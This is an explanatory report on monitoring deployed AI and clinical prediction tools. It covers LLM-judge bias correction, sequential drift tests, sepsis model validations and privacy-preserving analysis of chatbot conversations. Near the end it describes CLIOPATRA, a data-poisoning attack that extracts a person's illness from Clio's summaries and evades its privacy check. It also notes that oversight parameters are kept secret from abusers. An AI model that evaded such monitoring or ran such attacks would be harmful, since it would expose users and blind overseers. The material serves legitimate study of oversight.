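Suppose an LLM judge reads 5,000 of the clinic's conversations and marks the urgency level as correct in 92 per cent. A doctor checks 200 others, chosen at random, and finds 86 per cent correct. The judge marks 91 per cent of the same 200 as correct, so it overestimates accuracy by 5 points, and the corrected estimate of accuracy is 92 − 5 = 87 per cent.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. Its precision depends mainly on how often the judge and the doctor disagree. If the judge is too generous in 7 per cent of cases and too strict in 2 per cent, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of 2.1 points, against 2.5 for the doctor's 200 labels alone. Having the judge read 5,000 conversations therefore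 adds about as much information as 65 more human labels, which is a useful but modest gain.

Adding a weak judge can make an estimate less precise. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in 68.34 per cent of comparisons between chatbots. If each side wins half the time, the human votes have a variance of 0.25 and the differences between the judge's votes and theirs have a variance of about 0.32, so the simple formula would be less precise than the human votes alone. The usual remedy is to multiply g by a factor λ in both sums, where λ = 0 ignores the judge. Even at the best λ, this judge would improve precision only as much as collecting about 15 per cent more human votes. The paper therefore uses a classifier, trained to predict where the judge and people will agree, to filter out unreliable machine labels.

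*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested the correction in a production A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product. The human labels must come from the same traffic as the machine labels. If the doctor checks only conversations that led to complaints, the correction measures the judge's mistakes only on those conversations. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies the method to AI evaluation also assumes that earlier answers do not influence which cases people label next.

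### Tests that allow constant checking

If the clinic tests its accuracy every Monday at the 5 per cent level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent weekly tests is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent. The clinic could divide the 5 per cent by 52, but each test would then need about 600 labels instead of 250 to catch a fall from 90 to 85 per cent with the same reliability. Retesting the accumulated data each week also produces too many false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard method set to a 10 per cent false alarm rate. The rate stayed within 10 per cent when they tested once, but soon exceeded it when they tested repeatedly as data came in.

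Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a band around the estimated error rate that has a chosen probability of containing the true rate at all times. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower edge of the band rises above the highest plausible error rate at launch plus a tolerance. The clinic can then check every day while keeping the chance of ever getting a false alarm below 5 per cent. The method also allows labels to arrive late or in batches.

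Such a test can work as a bet. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the error rate is above a limit, say 15 per cent. It multiplies its money by 1.85 after each wrong answer and by 0.85 after each right one. At an error rate of exactly 15 per cent, the average factor is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the monitor cannot expect to gain, and the chance that its money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the true error rate is 30 per cent, the money grows by about 7 per cent a case and typically reaches 20 units after some 40 cases. At a true rate of 20 per cent, the monitor would slowly lose money with these stakes. It would need smaller stakes and about 330 cases to reach 20 units.

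When the error rate can change, the guarantee applies to the average rate since launch, so the test responds slowly. If the assistant's error rate is 10 per cent for a year and then jumps to 20 per cent, the average takes another year to reach 15 per cent. The monitor can instead start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, which then covers the average time until a false alarm rather than the chance of ever having one.

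Zhang and colleagues combined this kind of sequential test with prediction-powered inference. They monitored a small language model answering benchmark questions and made the questions harder from step 200. Each step supplied one case labelled by a human and 15 labelled by a model. The true error passed the limit at step 280, and the combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when using the human labels alone. With GPT-4.1, a better labeller, the average alarm came at about step 450. The default settings allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, far more than the clinic would want, and lowering that chance would lengthen the delay. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) addresses the cost of labels more directly, using the machine labels to choose which cases people should label while keeping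 the result valid even when it is checked constantly.

### When a useful warning looks like a mistake

These methods assume that a system's output does not affect the label it is later checked against. A useful warning breaks that assumption because people act on it. Suppose a hospital tool flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without help. Nurses treat all 100 and prevent half of the deteriorations. The records then show 30 deteriorations, so the share of correct warnings appears to have dropped to 30 per cent. It would have been 60 per cent if the nurses had ignored the tool.

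In the notation above, monitoring requires p(y | x) without the intervention, but the records reflect p(y | x, action), and the action depends on the warning. A test that compares these records with the baseline will report concept drift. More labels do not help, because each label correctly records what happened to a patient after treatment. Dolin and colleagues list such feedback loops among the causes of concept drift. In their example, extra care prevents a readmission, and the model then treats the absence of a readmission as a sign of lower risk. If the developer retrains on these records, the next version may stop warning about the patients whom the warnings had helped.

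The clinic can reduce the problem by recording what staff did after each recommendation. It can also ask a doctor to judge urgency from what the patient reported at the time, rather than from the outcome. To measure outcomes without warnings, it would have to withhold warnings from some patients at random, which is hard to justify if the warnings work. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. In the clinic's case, acting on every warning leaves the least evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

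### The case for formal tests in health care

Despite these difficulties, Dolin and colleagues argue that statistical tests with stated error rates should be standard for predictive tools in health care. They cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI tools. Their procedure first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, a second test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful margin. The hospital then tries to identify the affected patients, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model. In current practice, they write, clinicians periodically check averages by hand and may notice a decline only after patients have been harmed.

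They also compare it with other approaches. Continual learning, which updates the model as data arrive, needs frequent labels and leaves regulators with a model that keeps changing. Bayesian change-point detection estimates the probability that a change has occurred, but it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify, and it does not show which patients the change affects. Conformal methods, which check whether new cases look exchangeable with the old data, work less well because patients at one site or in one season resemble each other.

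That last objection also applies to the proposed tests, which assume independent cases within each period. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that it is hard to tell concept drift from label shift with these tests when both occur. The advantage of their approach is that a hospital can state its false alarm rate and its tolerance in advance and let a regulator check them. But the hospital must count all its tests, because if it runs 20 monitors every week at the 5 per cent level, it should expect one false alarm a week.

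Few studies have tested whether formal monitoring helps in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 evaluated the approach offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from vendors and other sources outside the academic literature.

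### Drift in language models

Dolin and colleagues do not cover language models, whose inputs and outputs are free text. Free text does not come sorted into groups whose shares can be compared, and companies may not be allowed to read it. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's way of handling both problems. A language model describes each interaction along 21 dimensions, such as the user's intent, the subject and the expected format. Only these descriptions leave the live system, which serves hundreds of millions of users. Microsoft then compares the mix of interactions in live use with the mix in its test sets.

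For each dimension the score is

a = max(0, 1 − d / d̄),

where d is the distance between the two mixes and d̄ is the average distance after randomly reshuffling the test set's shares among the categories. With d = 0.12 and d̄ = 0.60, the score is 0.8. A total score gives more weight to dimensions that experts consider important and less to those that largely duplicate others. When the team generated artificial requests to match live use, the total reached about 0.9. The score shows whether the tests still resemble real use, and it contains no information about whether the answers are good. A change that none of the 21 dimensions captures will not appear in it.

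*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of choosing in advance what to monitor. A narrow measure is sensitive to the change engineers expect but may miss others, while a broad one is slow to detect any change. At each step, the paper's monitor uses past data to propose a feature that may have become more common, then bets that the next text will show more of it than a stored calibration set does. Because it bets before seeing the text, it cannot profit on average if nothing has changed. The guarantee on false alarms holds strictly only in the limit of a large calibration set, though 30 texts were enough in the experiments.

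In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience from 52 to 88 per cent. The monitor that detected the change fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts, and soon included one about whether a review mentioned the atmosphere. A fixed monitor given a description of the correct topic was surprisingly slow, because matching a topic to a direction in the numerical representation of text is difficult.

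They then tested the method on an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. This time the broad monitors outperformed the question-based one, because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions still helped with diagnosis by showing that doctors now made fewer edits to restructure notes or remove irrelevant content. Many of the rheumatologists reported that the notes had improved, so the monitors had correctly detected a change, but it was a change for the better. Fewer edits alone, like a falling overrule rate among the clinic's nurses, would not have shown whether the change was an improvement.

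Many requests have no single right answer, so the monitor has to track something other than accuracy, such as the share of replies that human reviewers accept. Prediction-powered inference can estimate that share from an LLM judge's grades and a set of human labels. The estimate stays valid when the judge is updated, as long as people keep supplying fresh labels, because these are used to measure the updated judge's bias. The method does not correct for a change in the reviewers. If a stricter doctor takes over at the clinic, quality will seem to fall even if the replies are just as good. To tell a stricter reviewer from worse replies, the clinic can keep a hundred old conversations and have each new reviewer grade them first.

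## Follow-up studies of clinical prediction tools

Hospitals can check predictions against outcomes more easily than most organisations, because they already record which patients needed intensive care, what they were diagnosed with and whether they died. If a hospital has also stored a tool's scores, researchers can work out afterwards how often the tool was right.

The basic design is external validation, in which researchers run the tool on patients whose records the developer did not use, usually at another hospital, and compare its accuracy with the developer's figure. They usually measure accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To find drift, researchers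 repeat the calculation for successive periods at the same hospital.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case concerns sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software that warns of sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that gives every patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

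Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in this study it was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67 per cent). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent of the total), and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. Clinicians had often acted already, and the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

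Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set their onset at the time a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that measure by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

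Other hospitals got very different results with the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied it across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran without sending any, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

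| Version and test | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's own figure | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Version 2, Epic's own figure | 0.83–0.86 | – |
| Version 2, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

The alert figures from the two studies are not directly comparable because the first study used a setting that caught a third of cases, while the second set each model to catch 60 per cent. Within the second study, though, the new version was better at every site, and its AUC was close to or above Epic's figure.

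Most alerts were still false because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, about 41 in 1,000 of the hospital stays the study analysed involved sepsis. Version 2 caught 25 of these, but it also raised alerts for 163 (17 per cent) of the other 959, so only 25 of 188 alerts (13 per cent) were right. Results look worse if researchers judge each score separately instead of each hospital stay. Staff would then have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours of an alert.

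The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour for patients without a blood count, so the study left out those who became septic in that hour. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the share of cases caught there falls from 60 to 42 per cent.

Results from one hospital do not carry over to another. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more patients. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues therefore recommends that each hospital validate the model locally. By August 2025, six months before the study appeared, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

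### Alerts that change the record

The sepsis studies also show how staff reactions can distort the data used to judge a tool. In the earlier example of the hospital warning tool, treatment prevented the outcome and made correct warnings look wrong. With sepsis, the staff's response to an alert can make a false alarm look correct. The 2026 study counted a patient as septic if an organ was failing and staff had ordered both a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing for some other reason, and an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. The record then meets the definition, and the false alarm counts as a success. A septic patient whom nobody suspects or treats does not count as a case.

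Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback may have inflated version 2's accuracy, but they give two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version arrived, and all four health systems had already been using version 1's alerts. This makes it unlikely that the switch introduced a new distortion, but it does not rule out one that both versions caused. Such a distortion would favour version 2 in the comparison, where only its alerts reached staff. Testing both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care, and nobody has measured the size of any effect.

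### Tracking the same tool for years

The US Veterans Health Administration gives millions of veterans a weekly score for their risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with actual outcomes. Among veterans in the top tenth of risk, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent, so there were about 18,000 more false positives in the final year than in the first. The AUC stayed stable, but the predicted probabilities became inaccurate for the patients at highest risk.

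The share of flags that were correct probably fell because hospital admissions and deaths became less common, not because the model got worse. The score is a percentile, so the system always flags about a tenth of veterans, however many are in danger. Over the period, the share of all veterans who went to hospital or died fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent, and the model caught about 48 per cent of them in both the first year and the last. Among 1,000 veterans, that means 18 correct flags out of 100 at the start and 14 out of 100 at the end, which accounts for nearly all of the decline. The drop in admissions and deaths also explains why retraining the model without the inputs that had shifted did not help.

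Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the pandemic, but their yearly figures suggest that it began earlier. The share of correct flags was still about 18 per cent for scores from December 2018 but fell to 15.7 per cent for scores from December 2019. Outcomes for the December 2019 scores were complete by March 2020, so the pandemic can have affected only the last weeks of that period.

Some agency offices use the score to track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. That figure stayed just under 3 per cent from 2018 to 2020, so it did not reveal the problem. But among the high-risk veterans who received such care, the share whom the model had wrongly flagged rose from 61 to 69 per cent. The researchers found this in a retrospective analysis that they began in 2023, three years after the largest drop. They recommend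 regular audits and real-time alerts, and discuss several repairs. Recalibrating the predicted probabilities would not change who is in the top tenth, because the ranking would stay the same, but a threshold that moves with the actual level of risk could change who is flagged.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four tools in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. The sepsis tool's AUC was 0.80 before launch, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope fell sooner, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69. A slope of 1 means that the predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones. Below 1, high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have seen almost no change in the first six months, although staff were already getting misleading probabilities.

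Outcomes took between a day and eight weeks to reach the records, depending on the tool. Missing inputs, such as a blood test that was still pending when the tool ran, were visible immediately. Missing inputs increased before or while calibration declined, and they were much more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients' age or sex were. With only four tools, this association does not show that missing data caused the decline, but a hospital can count empty fields every day with very little effort.

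Kopanitsa included only systems whose models and thresholds stayed the same throughout the study. The results therefore show what happens to unmaintained tools, and maintained ones may do better. The feedback problem could also have affected one outcome, because the first tool predicted transfer to intensive care and the ward team that reviewed its list of high-risk patients could influence who was transferred.

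*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses to choose which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In 2023 Clalit's laboratories began using a new kit to measure LDH, an enzyme that leaks from damaged tissue. The recorded values gradually shifted, although the patients had not changed, so the same number now meant something different. Clalit detected the shift by monitoring the model's inputs, without waiting for outcomes. Analysts then reran the model at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. LDH has little weight in the model, but according to the case study, the same shift in a more important input could have affected the final score.

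Most checks of radiology AI still consist of specialists reviewing small samples after the fact, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026). To get earlier warnings, the researchers trained five additional models to find brain bleeds and measured how many agreed with the main tool on each scan. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings about disagreement helped when the tool had reported a bleed. When it had reported none and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit. The extra models also need labelled scans for training, and they tend to fail on the subtle cases that radiologists find hard too.

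### Language models in the hospital

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework Stanford Health Care uses to monitor both its older prediction tools and its newer language-model tools. The framework covers whether a system runs, is accurate and benefits anyone. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if a figure changes and what that person should do.

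ChatEHR lets clinicians ask a language model questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports on its first three months after a broad launch in September 2025. About 30 per cent of requests were for summaries, so the team used an automated method to check summaries against patients' records and count unsupported claims, meaning those that had no basis in the record or contradicted it. The rate stayed about the same, at 2.49 unsupported claims per summary in the July pilot and 2.33 after the launch, while the number of users rose from 150 to more than 1,000. A manual review of the pilot's errors found that the model often confused the order of events, misreported laboratory values or named the wrong person for an action.

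User feedback was less complete, because only about 5 per cent of users rated any answers. Two-thirds of their ratings were positive. Summaries of the patient's history got 73 per cent approval, and answers about what was delaying a discharge got 96 per cent. These ratings do not measure accuracy, since a clinician who has not read the full record may approve a summary that contains an error.

Stanford also runs seven automated tasks on patient records, which are easier to check because each has a fixed purpose. For each new task, the team keeps a set of cases with answers agreed by clinicians and reruns them whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the underlying model. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same records, which can reveal a change in how staff document care or a fault in the data feed. One task identifies patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians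 agreed with 81 per cent of the suggestions they rated. Only 20 per cent of the patients they confirmed were then referred to inpatient hospice care, so a suggestion can be right without leading to a referral. Clinicians' ratings also cannot reveal suitable patients the tool missed.

Evidence of benefit is weaker. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR's chat interface saves $2.2 million worth of clinicians' time a year, compared with about $20,000 in model fees. The estimate assumes that each of about 300 queries a day saves ten minutes, but nobody measured the time saved. Shah and colleagues also note that the saved minutes often come in fragments too short for other work.

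Monitoring each task separately would be impractical for such a tool, because the Stanford team found 849 distinct kinds of medical request in the chat logs. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that hospitals should instead monitor the general capabilities that many tasks share. It also questions whether drift away from the training data, the main concern with older tools, is the right way to understand how language models fail. For example, a hospital could track summarising across departments and notice a fault that appears only a few times in each. It would still need to check the riskiest uses separately, because an average can hide a problem in one group.

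Most answers also have no later event to compare them with. A sepsis prediction turns out right or wrong within days, but no entry in the record shows whether a summary helped a doctor choose the right treatment. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework written mostly by Google employees, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) propose that monitoring should eventually extend to people's health outcomes. They warn that separate data systems may prevent this. A chatbot company, like the clinic's vendor, does not see a person's later diagnosis.

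## Measuring what people use AI for from conversation records

A chatbot company's records of what people asked and what the model replied are the main evidence about inputs. The conversations can include private details about illnesses, debts and marriages, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Developers therefore have a language model read the conversations and show analysts only totals and summaries.

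### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to measure what people use AI for, now called Anthropic Insights. The system starts with a random sample, and the results depend on whether analysts sample conversations or replies. For example, if 90 conversations contain one reply each and ten contain 20, the long conversations make up 10 per cent of a sample of conversations. If analysts instead sample replies and keep the conversation each one came from, the long conversations make up about 69 per cent, because they contain 200 of the 290 replies. Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations to measure general use and replies to compare languages.

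A small, cheap model then reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted and in which language. It is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. If the clinic used this method on its own records, and a patient wrote that she was 54, ran the bakery in a named village and had had chest pain since Tuesday, the model should record only that the user asked whether chest pain needs urgent care.

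Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts these lists into k groups. It places k centres among the lists, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses k, which can be in the thousands. Anthropic keeps the values of k it uses secret because they could help an abuser work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

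A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each group. It reads 50 answers from the group and the 50 nearest answers outside it so that it can describe what sets the group apart. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow tasks.

Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs the limit on accounts because one person could hold 500 conversations about the same lawsuit. Finally, a model rates how easily each description could identify someone, from 1 (a single person or small group) to 5 (nobody), and Clio deletes descriptions that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues accept a score of 3, which means that the details could fit a few thousand people. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

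These protections apply to research on general use, for which Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says employees get no access to raw conversations. When Anthropic searches for abuse, it turns off the size limits and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

### How accurate the groups are

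To test Clio, reviewers read 200 conversations and found that the model had summarised 96 per cent of them accurately. Most errors came from long conversations, where the summary left out some of the requests. Reviewers also judged that about 3 per cent of conversations did not belong in the group Clio had put them in. Tamkin and colleagues then generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, with known topics, and Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the correct one of 20 categories. In a similar set about harmful subjects, it categorised 84 per cent correctly.

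An automated privacy check of 5,000 real conversations found identifying information in about 10 per cent of the conversations, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The checker was a model that had scored 98 per cent on a separate test with invented private details.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers that the accuracy figures apply only to what a conversation is about. Answers to questions about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings are less reliable. If researchers ask for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong. The instructions for naming groups also favour names that clearly describe harm, so a correct answer without caveats may end up in a group labelled "overconfidence".

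Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends using open-ended groups to discover kinds of behaviour and a classifier with fixed categories to count them.

### Fixed categories and the ChatGPT study

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming, sorted conversations into fixed categories. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, while programming and self-expression made up relatively small shares. Educated users in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work, and writing was the most common work task.

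The study covered the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10 per cent of the world's adults were using it. The study used 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Deming explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that GPT-5 classified messages by topic, the user's intent and satisfaction, whether they concerned work, and how they related to common job tasks.

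Fixed categories let researchers compare one month with the next and test the classifier against labels that people give public conversations using the same categories. But researchers can count only the uses they thought to include. Clio's groups contained uses that few researchers would have listed in advance, such as interpreting dreams or running a tabletop role-playing game.

The two studies also describe different services. In the million conversations that Tamkin and colleagues sampled in October 2024, building web and mobile applications was the largest category, at over 10 per cent. They also ran Clio on two public collections. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contained many attempts to test a model's limits. The mix of uses depends heavily on who uses a service and why, so none of these records shows what people in general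 do with AI.

### The usage reports of 2026

Anthropic now publishes its analyses as a regular series, the Economic Index. For the January 2026 report, it asked Claude fixed questions about each transcript, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave the model and whether the model succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). The March report (Anthropic, 2026) covered a single week in February, but the next report showed that a week can be unusual.

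Anthropic sampled conversations continuously for its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A study that sampled only that week would have badly overstated how often people ask about tax.

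The June report also classified what each conversation produced. Explanations made up 17 per cent, documents and reports 15 per cent, and guidance 11 per cent. Anthropic linked the usage of about 9,700 people to their survey answers, which showed a weakness in inferring occupations from tasks. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but only 4 per cent of sessions involved management tasks. This method would misclassify a manager who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula as an analyst.

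The same difference between frequency and importance appeared in a study of scientific work that Anthropic released on 5 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of 207,049 sessions, and 48.1 per cent of those in Claude Code. But the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked having ideas and gathering data as more important to results. Usage records count how often people ask for help, so they may understate the importance of rare requests.

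### Counting people in crisis

Rare events are much harder to count than common topics. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental-health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
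| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row.

Journalists converted the percentages into numbers of people. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) multiplied 0.15 per cent by more than 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million. Its headline also replaced showing suicidal intent with discussing suicide, a broader category that includes a student writing an essay on suicide prevention.

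OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that might change substantially, and warned that later figures might not be comparable with them. It also compared the task with testing for a rare disease, where false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they did with the sepsis alerts.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of conversations involve a real crisis, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of those (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). Among 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 real cases and 999 of the other 99,900. Only 8 per cent of its 1,089 flags are correct. A company that reported the share of conversations flagged, 1.09 per cent, as the share in crisis would overstate the true share almost elevenfold.

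If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them with the same reasoning that the clinic used to estimate its true share of emergencies. With q for the flagged share, the prevalence π is

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, the correct 0.1 per cent. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a tiny error in the assumed specificity ruins the result:

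| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.11% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity can double the estimated share of conversations that involve a crisis or push it below zero, while an error of 10 points in sensitivity barely changes it. To measure a specificity of 99 per cent to within 0.1 points, with 95 per cent confidence, reviewers would need to check about 38,000 conversations that do not involve a crisis.

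Specificity can also change over time. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. If a similar game became popular, the number of flags could rise without a change in harmful use.

Reviewers could instead read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 500 and found 41 real crises, they could estimate, without knowing the classifier's specificity, that correctly flagged crises make up between 0.06 and 0.12 per cent of all conversations. Crises the classifier misses are harder to find, because there would be only ten among the 98,911 unflagged conversations. Reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 of those conversations, on average, to find one. They would also be reading the conversations that users most want to keep private.

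OpenAI published no error rates for the detector behind its estimate that 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning. That figure cannot be the raw output of a detector with 99 per cent specificity per user, which would flag about 1 per cent of users even if nobody were in danger. Counting by user also gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports over 18 billion messages a week from more than 700 million people, or about 26 each. If a detector wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 0.26 per cent of people who sent 26 messages, which is more than the share OpenAI reported. The published figures are therefore good evidence that OpenAI finds such conversations every week, but much weaker evidence of how many people are in crisis.

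Developers can reduce false alarms by screening in stages. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. An automated screen selected 110,233 of 1,499,397 interactions from December 2025 (7.35 per cent) for closer analysis, and no person reviewed the raw text. The percentage does not measure how often something went wrong. Later stages help only if they do not repeat the mistakes of earlier ones.

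### Privacy against detail

Removing names from conversations does not make them anonymous. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) points out that unusual language can identify its writer, and recommends restricting access and keeping less data. In Microsoft's study of Bing Copilot, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses before the researchers received the data. The researchers analysed files containing only the classifiers' output and published only figures that covered more than 200 users.

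Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, argue that such layers of protection are not enough. They tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with real public ones. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could plant specially written conversations in the data. In up to 65 per cent of cases, the attacker learned the person's illness from the published summaries. When the attacker gave an answer, it was almost always right. The automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks. The attack reached fewer conversations when the total analysed was large, as it is in Anthropic's own studies.

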